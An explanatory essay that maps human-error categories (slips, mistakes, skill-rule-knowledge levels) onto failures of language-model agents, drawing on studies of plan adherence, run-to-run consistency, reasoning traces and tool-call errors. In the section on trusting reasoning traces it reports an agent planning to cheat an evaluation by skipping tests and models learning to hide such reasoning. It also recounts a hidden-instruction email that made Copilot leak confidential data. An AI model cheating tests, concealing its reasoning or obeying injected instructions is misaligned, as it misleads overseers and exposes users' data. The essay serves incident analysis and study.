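# Slips, mistakes and the skill-rule-knowledge levels as a way to sort AI agent failures

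## The human distinctions and where they come from

Human-error research is a field of psychology and engineering that studies why people who know how to do something still get it wrong. It has produced two well-known ways of sorting errors. One separates slips, where a sound plan is carried out wrongly, from mistakes, where the plan itself was wrong. The other ranks actions by how much deliberate thought controls them, from practised skill to stored rules to reasoning from knowledge. These ideas are most associated with Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, and James Reason, a British psychologist. According to the review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* (2021), many people in safety-critical industries learned the basics of the subject from the models of Rasmussen and Reason.

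All of this work concerns human beings. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Ordinary software called the scaffold builds the model's input from the task, the available tools and the history so far. The model writes some text, often including a reasoning trace in which it works out what to do, and then a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, a command or an edit, with named arguments. The scaffold runs the call and adds the result to the input. This loop repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit and stops it. An agent repairing a failing software test might search for the relevant function, open the file, change a line, run the test again and read the new error message. The full record of such a run is its trajectory. A failed trajectory usually contains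 a wrong step, and readers may be tempted to ask whether the agent meant to take it, as they would ask about a person.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason (2008) sorts human errors by first asking whether the person intended to act. If not, the event was an involuntary movement and does not count as an error. If the person intended to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but the person still missed the goal, the error is probably a mistake.

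A slip is an action that departs from what the actor intended, although the plan was sound, such as switching on the kettle when you want toast. A lapse is an intended step that the actor forgets or leaves out, such as taking the letter when you go out to post it. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows a wrong plan or judgement, as when a driver takes the motorway because it is usually quicker, on an afternoon when roadworks have closed it. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, attributes mistakes to failures in planning, lapses to failures in storing the plan in memory, and slips to failures in execution.

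An onlooker can see little of the difference between a slip and a mistake. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, and six people died. He told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker; he normally drove that route in a single-decker. Reason therefore classes the crash as a slip. If the driver had known what he was driving but misjudged the height of the bridge, the crash would have looked the same, but the error would have been a mistake.

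Omissions can also have several causes. A person may never have planned the missing step, may have forgotten it, or may have missed it while carrying out the plan, and a check that should have caught the gap may have failed too. Norman objected to classifying errors as omissions, commissions and substitutions because such lists grow long and do not help explain the mechanism. Alexander borrows terms from biology, calling the surface appearance of an error its phenotype and the underlying cause its genotype.

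The severity of an error's outcome is also a poor guide to its psychological cause. Using the wrong switch in a kitchen is funny and using the wrong control in a nuclear plant can be catastrophic, but the psychology may be identical. Reason complains that managers, journalists and lawyers keep looking for a monumental blunder behind every fatal accident.

### How an intention turns into the wrong action

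*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) proposes a theory of action to explain why people do something other than what they meant to do. The theory is based on roughly 1,000 reported incidents, 200 of them from Norman's own collection.

The unit of the theory is the schema, an organised piece of memory that can direct behaviour. An intention is the highest-level schema, which Norman calls the parent. Activating it activates child schemas for the component parts of the action, and these may have children of their own. Every schema has a level of activation and a set of trigger conditions. It fires when it is active enough and the situation matches its conditions closely enough. The more active it is, the less closely the situation has to match.

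Norman gives the example of driving home from the university. Once he decides to go home, he has little else to decide. The schemas for steering, braking and taking the right turns activate when they are needed, while he talks to a passenger. The route to the fish store is almost the same, with one deviation at a junction. If the schema for that deviation is not active enough when he reaches the junction, he follows his usual route home instead of going to the store.

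Things can go wrong at any point along this path, beginning with the intention. Norman classes bad goals and bad decisions as mistakes, so the slips that begin here come from intentions that are too vague or that rest on a misreading of the situation. A vague intention produces what he calls a description error, such as putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size opening, or throwing a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. A misread situation produces a mode error, named after text editors that have one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode would destroy the whole manuscript and then lose the ability to undo the damage.

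(Mode errors sit awkwardly here. The user does exactly what they meant to do, under a false belief about the state of the machine, and by Reason's test of intention that looks a good deal like a mistake. Norman counts it as a slip anyway.)

Activation can fail because the wrong schema becomes active or because the right one fades. The best-known error of the first kind is the capture error, in which a stronger habit takes over a similar sequence of actions. William James described absent-minded people who went upstairs to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another, and got into bed. One of Norman's informants, who had recently been playing cards, counted pages at a copying machine up to ten and continued with "Jack, Queen, King". Reason later estimated that about 40 per cent of all absent-minded slips are intrusions of strong habits. Something in the surroundings can also activate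 the wrong schema. A man standing outside an office meant to telephone the department secretary with its room number, but dialled the room number instead. When the right schema fades, people may stand in front of an open refrigerator wondering why they came, skip a step, or repeat one, such as pouring a second kettle of water into a full teapot.

Even when the right schemas are active, one can fire at the wrong moment or not at all. A runner was counting his steps and planning to say good morning to a woman ahead. When she greeted him, he answered "Thirty-three". Two competing schemas can also fire together and blend, as when someone undecided between "close" and "shut" says "clut". And someone who has thought about asking for more coffee, but hasn't asked, may later complain that there is none.

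These headings overlap. Norman thought that most slips have several causes at once, and he admitted that many of his examples would fit under more than one heading. Alexander's summary puts capture errors under faulty triggering, whereas Norman had put them under faulty activation. Norman also refused to give percentages for his collection, because observers choose what to write down. The theory therefore describes well the ways an action can differ from what was intended, but it gives no estimate of how often each one happens.

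The distinction between slips and mistakes does explain why some errors are easier to notice than others. A person catches a slip by comparing what they did with what they intended, which only works if both are specified at the same level of detail. Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the right-hand mirror of a van but said "window" instead. Each time the passenger asked what he should do, the driver repeated the word, and this went on for several frustrating rounds. Norman explains that the driver was monitoring whether he had pronounced the word properly, which he had. When the intention itself is wrong, as in a mistake, comparing the action with the intention can't reveal the error because the two match.

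### Rasmussen's three levels

Norman took intentions as given, but Rasmussen wanted to know where the control of behaviour comes from. He was concerned with operators of industrial plants, who spend most days on routine work and then have to cope with an emergency nobody foresaw. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) distinguishes three levels of performance.

Once a person has formed an intention, skill-based behaviour runs smoothly and without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle or playing an instrument. The person may consciously adjust it in a general way ("careful, the road is slippery") but does not consciously steer each movement.

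At the rule-based level, a stored rule or procedure determines the order of these routines in a familiar kind of situation. The rule may come from experience, another person's instructions, a cookbook recipe, or earlier problem solving. Often the person never states the goal, because it is implicit in the situation that triggers the rule.

Knowledge-based behaviour begins when a person has no rule that fits the situation. The person has to make the goal explicit, consider different plans, and test their effects, either by trial and error or with a mental model of how the system works.

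An operator can read the same instrument as a *signal*, a *sign* or a *symbol*. Rasmussen's example is a flowmeter on a control panel. An operator who is holding the needle at a set point reads it as a continuous signal and corrects each deviation. If the valve is shut and the needle is away from its proper mark, the same operator may read it as a sign that calls for a standard act, recalibrating the meter. If the needle is still off after recalibration, there is no standard act left. The operator then reads it as a symbol, something to reason with, and has to think about the pipes and consider that there might be a leak.

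The shift from signs to symbols is hard to make. Rasmussen illustrates the difficulty with testimony to Congress from the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. One said that the indicators suited the emergencies the designers had anticipated but could lead to wrong inferences in any other. Another said that the crew had been trying to work out which procedure to follow, but nobody had written one for what was happening.

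Rasmussen warns that the boundary between the skill-based and rule-based levels is "not quite distinct". It depends on the person's training and attention, so the same task can be at different levels for a novice and an expert, or for one expert on different days. As a rough guide, he says that people can generally report the rules they use but cannot describe how they control a skilled performance. Smith (2002), in *Rasmussen's (1983) "Typical Levels of Performance" Omega*, turns this into a strict test, under which anything a person cannot explain must be skill-based. That is probably too strict, because it makes the level of an action depend on how well someone can describe it, and because Rasmussen himself says that the levels interact and are not alternatives. For example, a person following a rule may at the same time be reasoning about whether the rule is working.

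### Reason's error-modelling system

Reason wanted a single scheme to cover both the absent-minded slips that he and Norman had collected and the bad decisions that other psychologists studied. King Saud University's *Human Error Performance Levels and Error Types* (2012), a set of lecture slides on Reason's work, describes nuclear accidents that show why a simple division into slips and mistakes was too coarse.

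A slip occurred at the Oyster Creek plant in 1979, when an operator who meant to close valves A and E also closed B and C. At Ginna in 1982, operators trying to lower the pressure in the reactor coolant system repeatedly opened and shut a relief valve, which stuck open the fourth time. This was a mistake, because they did what they intended but the strategy was wrong. The Oyster Creek operators also made a second error. They took the water level in one part of the vessel, 160.8 inches, for the level inside the shroud around the core. The two levels are usually the same, but because of the closed valves, the water in the shroud stood only 56 inches above the fuel. A low-level alarm began three minutes into the event and kept sounding, but half an hour passed before anyone discovered the error.

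The operators' reading was by definition a mistake, since they acted as they intended but on a wrong judgement. It also looked like a slip, because a familiar interpretation had displaced the correct one, much as the habit of driving home displaces a planned stop at the fish store. Reason calls this "strong but wrong". The rule "this gauge gives the level in the core" was strong because it had been right nearly every time.

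In *Human Error*, Reason (1990) used Rasmussen's levels to divide mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. His Generic Error-Modelling System describes how control passes between the levels during a task.

1. A person in familiar surroundings runs off routine actions more or less automatically. From time to time they make an attentional check: are the actions going to plan, and is the plan still good enough to reach the goal?
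2. If a check finds a problem, the person looks for a stored rule that fits. They match the local signs to a known pattern (if the situation looks like this, the system is in that state) and apply the remedy that goes with it. If the remedy fails, they try another rule.
3. When no rule gives a satisfactory answer, the person has to reason from what they know about how the system works. People put this off. They much prefer recognising a pattern to calculating an answer.

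Skill-based slips and lapses are failures of monitoring that occur before the person has noticed any problem. Most happen because the person did not check what they were doing at a critical moment, such as at the junction on the way to the fish store. Some happen because the person checked at a bad moment. Someone who stops in the middle of a routine to ask how far they have got may think they are further along than they are and skip a step, or think they are less far along and repeat one.

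Errors made after a person notices a problem are failures of problem solving. In a rule-based mistake, the person applies a good rule where it does not fit, or applies a bad rule. A family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses the meningitis has misapplied a good rule. The technician who rewired a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster followed a bad one, since he habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. By 2008 Reason also listed a third form, the failure to apply a good rule, which may be either an error or a deliberate violation. A knowledge-based mistake is a wrong diagnosis or plan that someone works out when no stored rule fits the situation.

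*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* uses medication errors to illustrate slips, lapses, rule-based mistakes and knowledge-based mistakes. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives the dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease but uses the wrong formula has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment, not knowing that kidney disease requires one, has made a knowledge-based mistake. At least three of these four errors give the patient the wrong dose.

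Reason separates the resulting types along several dimensions, of which these are the main ones:

| Dimension | Skill-based slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of activity | Routine action | Problem solving | Problem solving |
| Focus of attention | On something other than the task | On the problem | On the problem |
| Control mode | Mainly automatic | Mainly automatic | Limited, conscious |
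| Predictability | Largely predictable, strong-but-wrong | Largely predictable, strong-but-wrong | Variable |
| Errors relative to opportunities | Many errors, small share of opportunities | Many errors, small share of opportunities | Few errors, large share of opportunities |
| Ease of detection | Usually quick and effective | Difficult, often needs outside help | Difficult, often needs outside help |

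Rule-based mistakes, in the middle column, share their control mode, predictability and low rate with slips, but they are as hard to detect as knowledge-based mistakes. An outsider could often have predicted that a rule would be misapplied, but the person applying it is badly placed to notice. Sorting errors only into slips and mistakes hides this combination.

Mistakes of either sort are hard to detect partly because there may be no clear standard to compare them with. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason observes that the ideal plan is not always obvious, so people can keep arguing about a mistake after they have found it. Slips, such as confusing the kettle with the toaster, don't lead to this kind of argument.

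In the row on opportunities, error counts and error rates rank routine and unfamiliar work in opposite orders. Suppose an operator performs 1,000 routine steps in a week and gets five wrong, and also meets ten unfamiliar problems and gets three wrong. Routine work has produced more errors, but the operator fails on only 0.5 per cent of routine steps, compared with 30 per cent of unfamiliar problems. Reason's claim is about the rates, and his table states it without numbers. Safety engineers quantify these rates as human error probabilities, the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities for error.

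His types also differ in how far people anticipated the change that led to the error. In a slip, the person typically knew about the change, such as needing to go to the fish store today, but did not remember it at the right time. In a rule-based mistake, people had anticipated that kind of change but did not know when it would come. Knowledge-based mistakes follow changes that nobody had prepared for.

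There are two ways this framework might fail to carry over to a language model in a loop. Agent errors might not sort into these types, because the sorting depends on what the actor intended and how automatic the action was, and an agent may have no good counterpart to either. Or the errors might sort well enough but not follow the human order of reliability. People are more reliable in routine action than when they have to reason about something new. An agent could conceivably be the reverse, botching a simple edit halfway through a good diagnosis of an unfamiliar bug.

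Writing about the artificial intelligence programs of his day, Rasmussen argued that matching people's successes does not show that a program works the way they do, and that the cases where it breaks down are the informative ones.

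## What counts as an agent's intention and its level of control

To call an action a slip, an investigator has to know what the person meant to do. The Welsh bus driver could tell the inquest what he had been thinking. You can ask an agent why it did something, but its answer is newly generated text that may have little to do with what produced the action. Anyone sorting agent errors therefore has to use something in the record as a proxy for the intention.

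### One wrong edit, two kinds of error

In a constructed example, a coding agent has to fix a test that reports dates one day late. The cause is a time-zone conversion in utils/time.py.

The agent makes a slip if the plan in its reasoning trace names utils/time.py but it edits utils/timer.py, a neighbouring file that measures how long functions take to run. It makes a rule-based mistake if it finds the right place but subtracts one day from the result, a familiar repair for off-by-one errors. The test now passes, but the conversion is still wrong, and some dates that used to be right come out a day early. The agent makes a knowledge-based mistake if it finds no familiar pattern, concludes that the database stores wrong dates, and rewrites the storage code.

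In a variant of the slip, the agent has seen both file names in a directory listing, and its plan reads "fix the conversion in utils/timer.py". It makes the same edit as before, but the error is now a mistake because the action matches the plan and the plan is wrong. The agent "believed" that utils/timer.py held the conversion, in the limited sense that it treated that file as the place to look throughout its plan and earlier steps.

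Someone who sees only the edit can't tell these two cases apart. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) compares Erik Hollnagel's classification of errors, the leading one based on surface appearance, with Reason's, which is based on cause. On Hollnagel's list, the edit to utils/timer.py is an intrusion (an unplanned action) and the untouched utils/time.py is an omission, whatever the agent's plan was. Reason's slips include "perceptual confusion", in which someone performs the right action on a wrong target that resembles the right one. This fits only the first version of the wrong-file edit.

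Bolton tries to combine the two approaches by asking where behaviour departs from a model of the task and what information the person failed to attend to at that point. He can concentrate on slips because he assumes a trained operator who knows the procedure. But whether an AI agent had the right procedure at all is often in dispute.

### The written plan

The plan in the reasoning trace is the most obvious stand-in for an agent's intention. The test is whether the action departs from that plan. This test classifies both versions of the wrong-file edit correctly.

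Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test on a large scale in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* Three models each chose a style of planning, wrote a plan, and then worked through the task in an ordinary loop with the plan in view. A program checked whether the planned steps appeared in the right order among the agent's actions, allowing extra actions in between. The tasks came from four benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) covering household chores in a simulated world, web browsing and software repair. According to the study's summary, only 22–45 per cent of runs on three of the four benchmarks kept to the plan's structure. The detailed results go as low as 12 per cent, for one model on software repair. In the household tasks, agents kept to 37–50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21 per cent of plans with six or seven.

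Not all the other runs are slips. An agent that drops a step after reading new output may have forgotten the step or sensibly changed its plan, but the program counts both as departures. In the date example, the agent might open utils/time.py, find that it only passes the work on to a third file, and edit that file instead. The program would count this as a departure from the written plan, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

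People find the comparison hard too. When two annotators judged 100 of the household trajectories, their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with each of them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. An experimenter can avoid some of this difficulty by supplying a correct plan, so that only the execution is in question, but someone investigating an ordinary failed run can't do that.

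### The instructions

A second candidate for the agent's intention is what the user or developer told it to do. An action fails this test if it departs from those instructions, and applying the test doesn't require trusting the reasoning trace.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a software-repair scaffold, with four models. The standard instructions told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch it and validate the patch. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier problems and followed the instructions more closely on harder ones. When the researchers moved the reproduction test to after the patch, Devstral-small still wrote it first. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents favoring a workflow that suits them over the prescribed order.

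Some of this disobedience paid off. With no plan in the prompt, agents fixed fewer bugs overall, but each model also fixed between 11 and 34 that it had missed under the standard plan. Much of that was luck, and only 4 to 16 per model held up when the researchers repeated the runs. In those cases the agents had written faulty reproduction tests, as instructed, and then kept trying to satisfy them. (The researchers suspect that some of the fixes made without a plan came from solutions the models had seen in training.)

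An agent can therefore depart from its instructions without slipping, and it can follow them and still fail. If the user has only asked for the test to pass, subtracting one day does what the user asked. The user never mentioned utils/timer.py, so the instructions can show that the wrong-file edit failed, but not whether the agent planned to edit the right file.

### What the agent usually does

The third candidate for the agent's intention is what it usually does over many runs from the same starting point, which requires no text from the agent. If it does the right thing on most runs, that counts as what it was trying to do, and an occasional failure counts as a slip.

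The way agents vary gives this idea some support. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. Agents were fairly consistent in choosing the same tools in the same order, with an average score of 0.87, but less consistent in the arguments they gave those tools, at 0.69. A file path is an argument, so an occasional utils/timer.py among many correct paths would lower the argument score. Arguments can also vary harmlessly, as when two searches use different words to look for the same thing.

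The repeated-runs test is of little use when a model seldom succeeds. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares four models on software repairs, running each model five times on each of 50 tasks. On a subset of ten tasks, the Claude model succeeded in 58 per cent of its runs and the Llama model in 4 per cent. A model that succeeds 4 per cent of the time rarely has a majority of correct runs to treat as its intention. The test would then classify nearly all of its failures as mistakes, including a careless edit in the middle of a good plan.

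Even with a capable model, variation between runs doesn't show whether a failure is a slip or a mistake. A language model normally chooses each piece of its output at random from the likely continuations, so a bad plan can turn up by chance. In three runs out of ten, the agent might write that the database is at fault and then rewrite the storage code as planned, which would be a mistake despite being rare. A slip can recur every time. If utils/timer.py is a much more common path than utils/time.py in the code the model learned from, the agent might name the right file in its plan and edit the wrong one in all ten runs. Norman would call this a capture error, like meaning to stop at the fish store every Friday and driving straight home instead.

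### Bias and variance

The most ambitious attempt to sort AI errors by how much they vary is Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess". Their method splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct answer, and variance measures how much individual attempts scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. At 0 the model makes the same errors every time, and at 1 its errors are all inconsistent.

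Bias can't be equated with mistakes, or variance with slips, as the arithmetic for software repair shows. Hägele and colleagues record a 1 for each test that the agent's code passes and a 0 for each that it fails, and measure the squared distance from a perfect score. With a single test that passes in a share *p* of runs, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, therefore equals the pass rate *p*.

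If the date-repair agent passes in seven runs out of ten, the error is 0.3, of which 0.09 is squared bias and 0.21 is variance, and the error-incoherence is 0.7. These figures are the same whether the three failures were wrong-file edits or rewrites of the storage code, because the method measures outcomes and doesn't compare actions with plans. If the agent edits the wrong file in all ten runs, the error-incoherence drops to 0, and a pure slip looks like perfectly consistent misbehaviour.

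Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, does show some real patterns. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from several 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, safety questions and software repair. Models were more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions usually produce longer reasoning, so the researchers also split attempts at the same question into longer and shorter halves. The longer half was more incoherent, although the two were about equally accurate. In one family of models, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

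Critics on the forum LessWrong objected to the definition and that conclusion. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM points out that a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, counts as highly coherent. A model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance counts as very incoherent, even though it is rarely wrong. A reply to the post, apparently from one of the researchers, accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI alignment.

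The essay *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short attempts. A long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so the extra variance might come from the questions rather than the models. This seems a fair objection to the causal reading, though it doesn't refute the correlation.

### Whether the reasoning trace can be trusted

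The written plan is the only one of the three stand-ins for intention that distinguishes the two versions of the wrong-file edit. But it does so only if the reasoning trace is connected to the action.

A model's reasoning trace sometimes leaves out what influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with irrelevant cues that pointed towards particular answers. The models followed the cues without mentioning them in their explanations. Other traces are very revealing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. The paper adds that if developers penalise a model in training for reasoning about such cheating, it can learn to hide the behaviour. How far an investigator can rely on a trace therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the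 model.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) uses a Texas Hold'em poker simulator to examine separately whether an agent's conclusion follows from its reasoning and whether its action follows from its conclusion.

The second step was very reliable. When agents had to put their decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted it in only 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Wang also tried a cruder method, a program that searched the free text for phrases such as "best to call". It found contradictions in 26 per cent of the decisions it could extract for Haiku and 22 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most of these were false positives, because the agents had considered several moves in passing and the program had picked out the wrong one. Counting slips by automatically comparing traces with actions could produce mostly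 false ones for the same reason.

The low figures make agents look a little more reliable than they are, though, because the labelled decision is a single word that comes just before the action. A coding agent may have to carry a file name from its plan through dozens of steps before it makes the edit.

### A wrong conclusion from correct premises

For the first step, Wang had Haiku play 150 hands and write four labelled lines before each move: its *equity* (roughly its chance of winning the pot), the *pot odds* (the cost of calling divided by what the pot would hold after the call), the betting rule, and its decision. The rule was to fold if its equity was below the pot odds, raise if its equity exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. The simulator estimated the equity separately by playing out 500 random continuations.

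Haiku chose a different move from the simulator's reference strategy in 731 of 1,928 readable decisions, and Wang could trace the cause in 653 of them. Of those 653, 37.8 per cent had an equity estimate that was badly off, and 28.8 per cent were borderline. The remaining 33.4 per cent, or 218 decisions, were rule misapplications, in which the agent gave a reasonable estimate and the correct rule but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

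In one of these, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise, since 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. The agent called instead, explaining that its hand was marginal against several opponents.

Of the 218 misapplications, all but one (99.5 per cent) were passive, with the agent calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Any departure from a required raise is passive, because no move is more aggressive, so this percentage depends on how often the rule required a raise. That weakens Wang's argument that an agent that simply couldn't compare two numbers would err about equally in both directions. The size of the errors is better evidence. The agent's own equity estimate exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, so these weren't near misses.

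Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and not to add caveats about the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. This suggests that the caveats caused some of the misapplications, although the agent still broke the rule fairly often when told not to add them.

For the second model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, rule misapplications made up only 8.4 per cent of the 466 interpretable errors, and just over half of its errors came from bad equity estimates. The model produced readable answers only 62 per cent of the time, but Wang thinks the gap between the models is too wide for the missing answers to explain.

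A wrong inference from correct premises is a mistake by Reason's test, though one could call it a slip because the agent set out to apply a rule and failed to do so. On that reading, in Norman's terms, the parent intention (apply the rule) was sound and one of its child schemas (compare the numbers, choose the move) went wrong. But the agent decided to call, gave a reason for calling, and called, so the action went as intended and the judgement behind it was wrong. The error comes closest to Reason's third form of rule-based error, the failure to apply a good rule.

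The reason the agent gives in the trace makes this look more like a mistake than a slip. If it had written that 0.42 is greater than 0.217 and then put "fold" without giving a reason, "slip" would be the more natural word.

Wang's prompt gave the agent the rule word for word and told it to copy the rule out, so the restatement is weak evidence that the agent had adopted it. The rule is also a crude guide to poker, and a strong human player might well call with a middling hand against several opponents. So the agent may have been trying to win chips, even though this meant breaking a rule it had written down.

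### What the three levels could mean for a model

Applying Rasmussen's levels to a language model is a separate problem, because it isn't obvious what would count as practised routine, a stored rule or reasoning from knowledge.

*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) applies the levels to a simpler kind of machine, aircraft automation. Sensors and continuous control, as in an autopilot holding a course, correspond to skill. Programmed conditions that trigger an action correspond to rules. The main example is MCAS, the system involved in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. It pushed the nose down for 8.5 seconds at a time if one sensor showed a steep angle to the airflow, the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. A faulty sensor showed a steep angle from the start of the flight, although the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally.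 A person who knew how aircraft work and was watching that signal would have concluded that the sensor was broken.

One taxonomy sorts automation failures into four classes. Basic failures, such as a broken sensor, resemble skill-based errors. Design-induced failures, in which the system works as programmed but in a situation its designers didn't foresee, resemble rule-based errors. Coordination failures arise between the automation and its operators, for example when a pilot can't tell which mode an autopilot is in. In systemic failures, several functions interfere with one another or overwhelm the crew with alarms.

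They leave out the knowledge-based level because, in their view, current artificial intelligence is not really aware of its context and goals. That view was reasonable for autopilots and driving systems but is less convincing for language-model agents. Their description of this level doesn't require awareness. It involves keeping a model of the situation, comparing it with a goal and planning from the likely effects of different actions. An agent that suspects the database, inspects the stored dates, finds them correct and looks elsewhere does all of this, at least outwardly. An investigator can compare MCAS's behaviour with what its engineers intended because they wrote the conditions that set it off, whereas nobody wrote a condition telling a language model when to subtract a day from a date.

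For language models, the levels could be read in at least three ways.

**Familiarity from training.** On this reading, an action is routine if the model met many like it in training. This is closest to Rasmussen's view that a person's level of control depends on practice. The study by Liu and colleagues shows signs of such routines. With no plan in the prompt, Devstral-small still tended to find the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch, while the two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it. Familiarity is hard to measure because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. When the researchers repeated their study on a benchmark expected to overlap less with training data, agents followed the instructed plan 13 per cent less closely on average. But the new problems were also harder, so either unfamiliarity or difficulty could explain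 the drop.

**Amount of reasoning before acting.** An agent that acts at once would be at the skill-based level, and one that first considers several hypotheses would be at the knowledge-based level. The amount of reasoning is easy to measure but can mislead. A person's level depends on their knowledge and the situation, whereas a developer can turn a model's reasoning on or off, as Oota and colleagues did when they had models choose a planning style. Reasoning length also varies between attempts at the same question, though a person's level can vary from day to day too. More seriously, a long trace may only present a familiar answer as if the model had worked it out.

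**Presence of a written procedure.** People can take their rules from someone else's instructions, so an agent with a procedure in its prompt might be working at the rule-based level. Anyone can check whether the procedure is there, but its presence doesn't show that it controls what the agent does. In another of Wang's comparisons, the prompt contained the betting rule but didn't ask for any written working. Haiku matched the reference strategy in 54.6 per cent of decisions with this prompt and 53.1 per cent with no rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worse with this prompt than with any of the other three.

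The choice of reading changes how an error is classified. If an agent with no procedure in its prompt writes two pages of reasoning and then subtracts a day from the date, the error is rule-based on the first reading and knowledge-based on the second. On the third it can't be rule-based, because nobody gave the agent a rule. The first reading seems best, because only it explains why an agent might make a wrong repair so readily. Reasoning length and written procedures are better treated as clues to the level of control.

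### Doing without intentions

It is also possible to sort agent errors without deciding what the agent intended. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for investigating incidents in which agents cause harm. They look for causes in the system (such as its training data or scaffold), in the context (such as a misleading web page) and in what they call cognitive errors. These last fall under four functions:

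- *Observation*: the agent fails to detect an input or to give it enough attention.
- *Understanding*: it fails to see what the input means for the task.
- *Decision-making*: it fails to consider and choose properly between courses of action.
- *Action execution*: it carries out the chosen actions badly.

Their example is a coding assistant that has to add payments to a web application. It might overlook part of the existing code, misunderstand what a subscription involves, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling as it writes the code.

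Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in outputs or behaviour, and use the categories to suggest hypotheses that an investigator can check. The framework doesn't assume that agents have human-like cognition or that its steps match what happens inside them. An investigator can use "intention" in the same way, to say that an edit departed from the agent's plan without claiming that the agent had a human state of mind.

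Applying the framework still requires knowing what the agent planned. Leaving out error handling is a lapse if the agent had planned to include it. If the agent never considered it, the failure happened earlier, in understanding or decision-making. Editing utils/timer.py is a failure of execution if the plan named the other file, and a failure of observation or understanding if it didn't. Other published taxonomies of agent failure draw these boundaries differently.

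In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal a user's confidential data. Ezell and colleagues offer two explanations. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The public accounts fit both explanations, so an investigator would need the activity logs and reasoning traces to choose between them.

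## Execution slips: malformed calls, wrong edits and dropped steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to schedule a 30-minute meeting with Leo on Friday and email him the agenda. The agent correctly plans to create a calendar event and then send a message. It can still choose the wrong tool, such as one that edits existing events. It can choose the right tool but enter the duration as 180 minutes, or write the call in a form that the scaffold can't parse. It can invite a different Leo from the address book. Or it can create the event and then report that the task is finished when it hasn't sent the email.

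These errors count as slips and lapses only because we assumed in the example that the plan was right. In a real failure, an investigator finds a three-hour meeting in the calendar and has to work out whether the agent ever planned a 30-minute one.

### Seven ways to get a tool call wrong

*ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the errors that language models make when they call tools into seven types. The study tested 13 models on 150 queries about topics such as films, patents and spaceflight. Each prompt described the available tools, explained the call format and gave one worked example. The types describe only what the model did wrong, so the last two columns below add Reason's distinction.

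| Error type | What the model does | Slip or lapse if | Mistake if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient API calls | Makes too few calls to finish the task | It planned the missing call | It thought the task was complete, or relied on the wrong tool |
| Incorrect argument value | Gives a wrong value or omits a required argument | Its plan had the right value | It misread the request or guessed |
| Incorrect argument name | Invents a name for an argument | It had the right name but wrote another | It assumed the name |
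| Incorrect argument type | Gives text where the tool needs a number, for example | It knew which type the tool needed | It thought text would do |
| Repeated API calls | Makes exactly the same call again | It lost track of the first call | It expected a different result |
| Incorrect function name | Calls a tool that isn't on the list | It meant a listed tool but miswrote the name | It assumed that such a tool existed |
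| Invalid format | Writes a call that the scaffold can't parse | It knew the format | It guessed the format |

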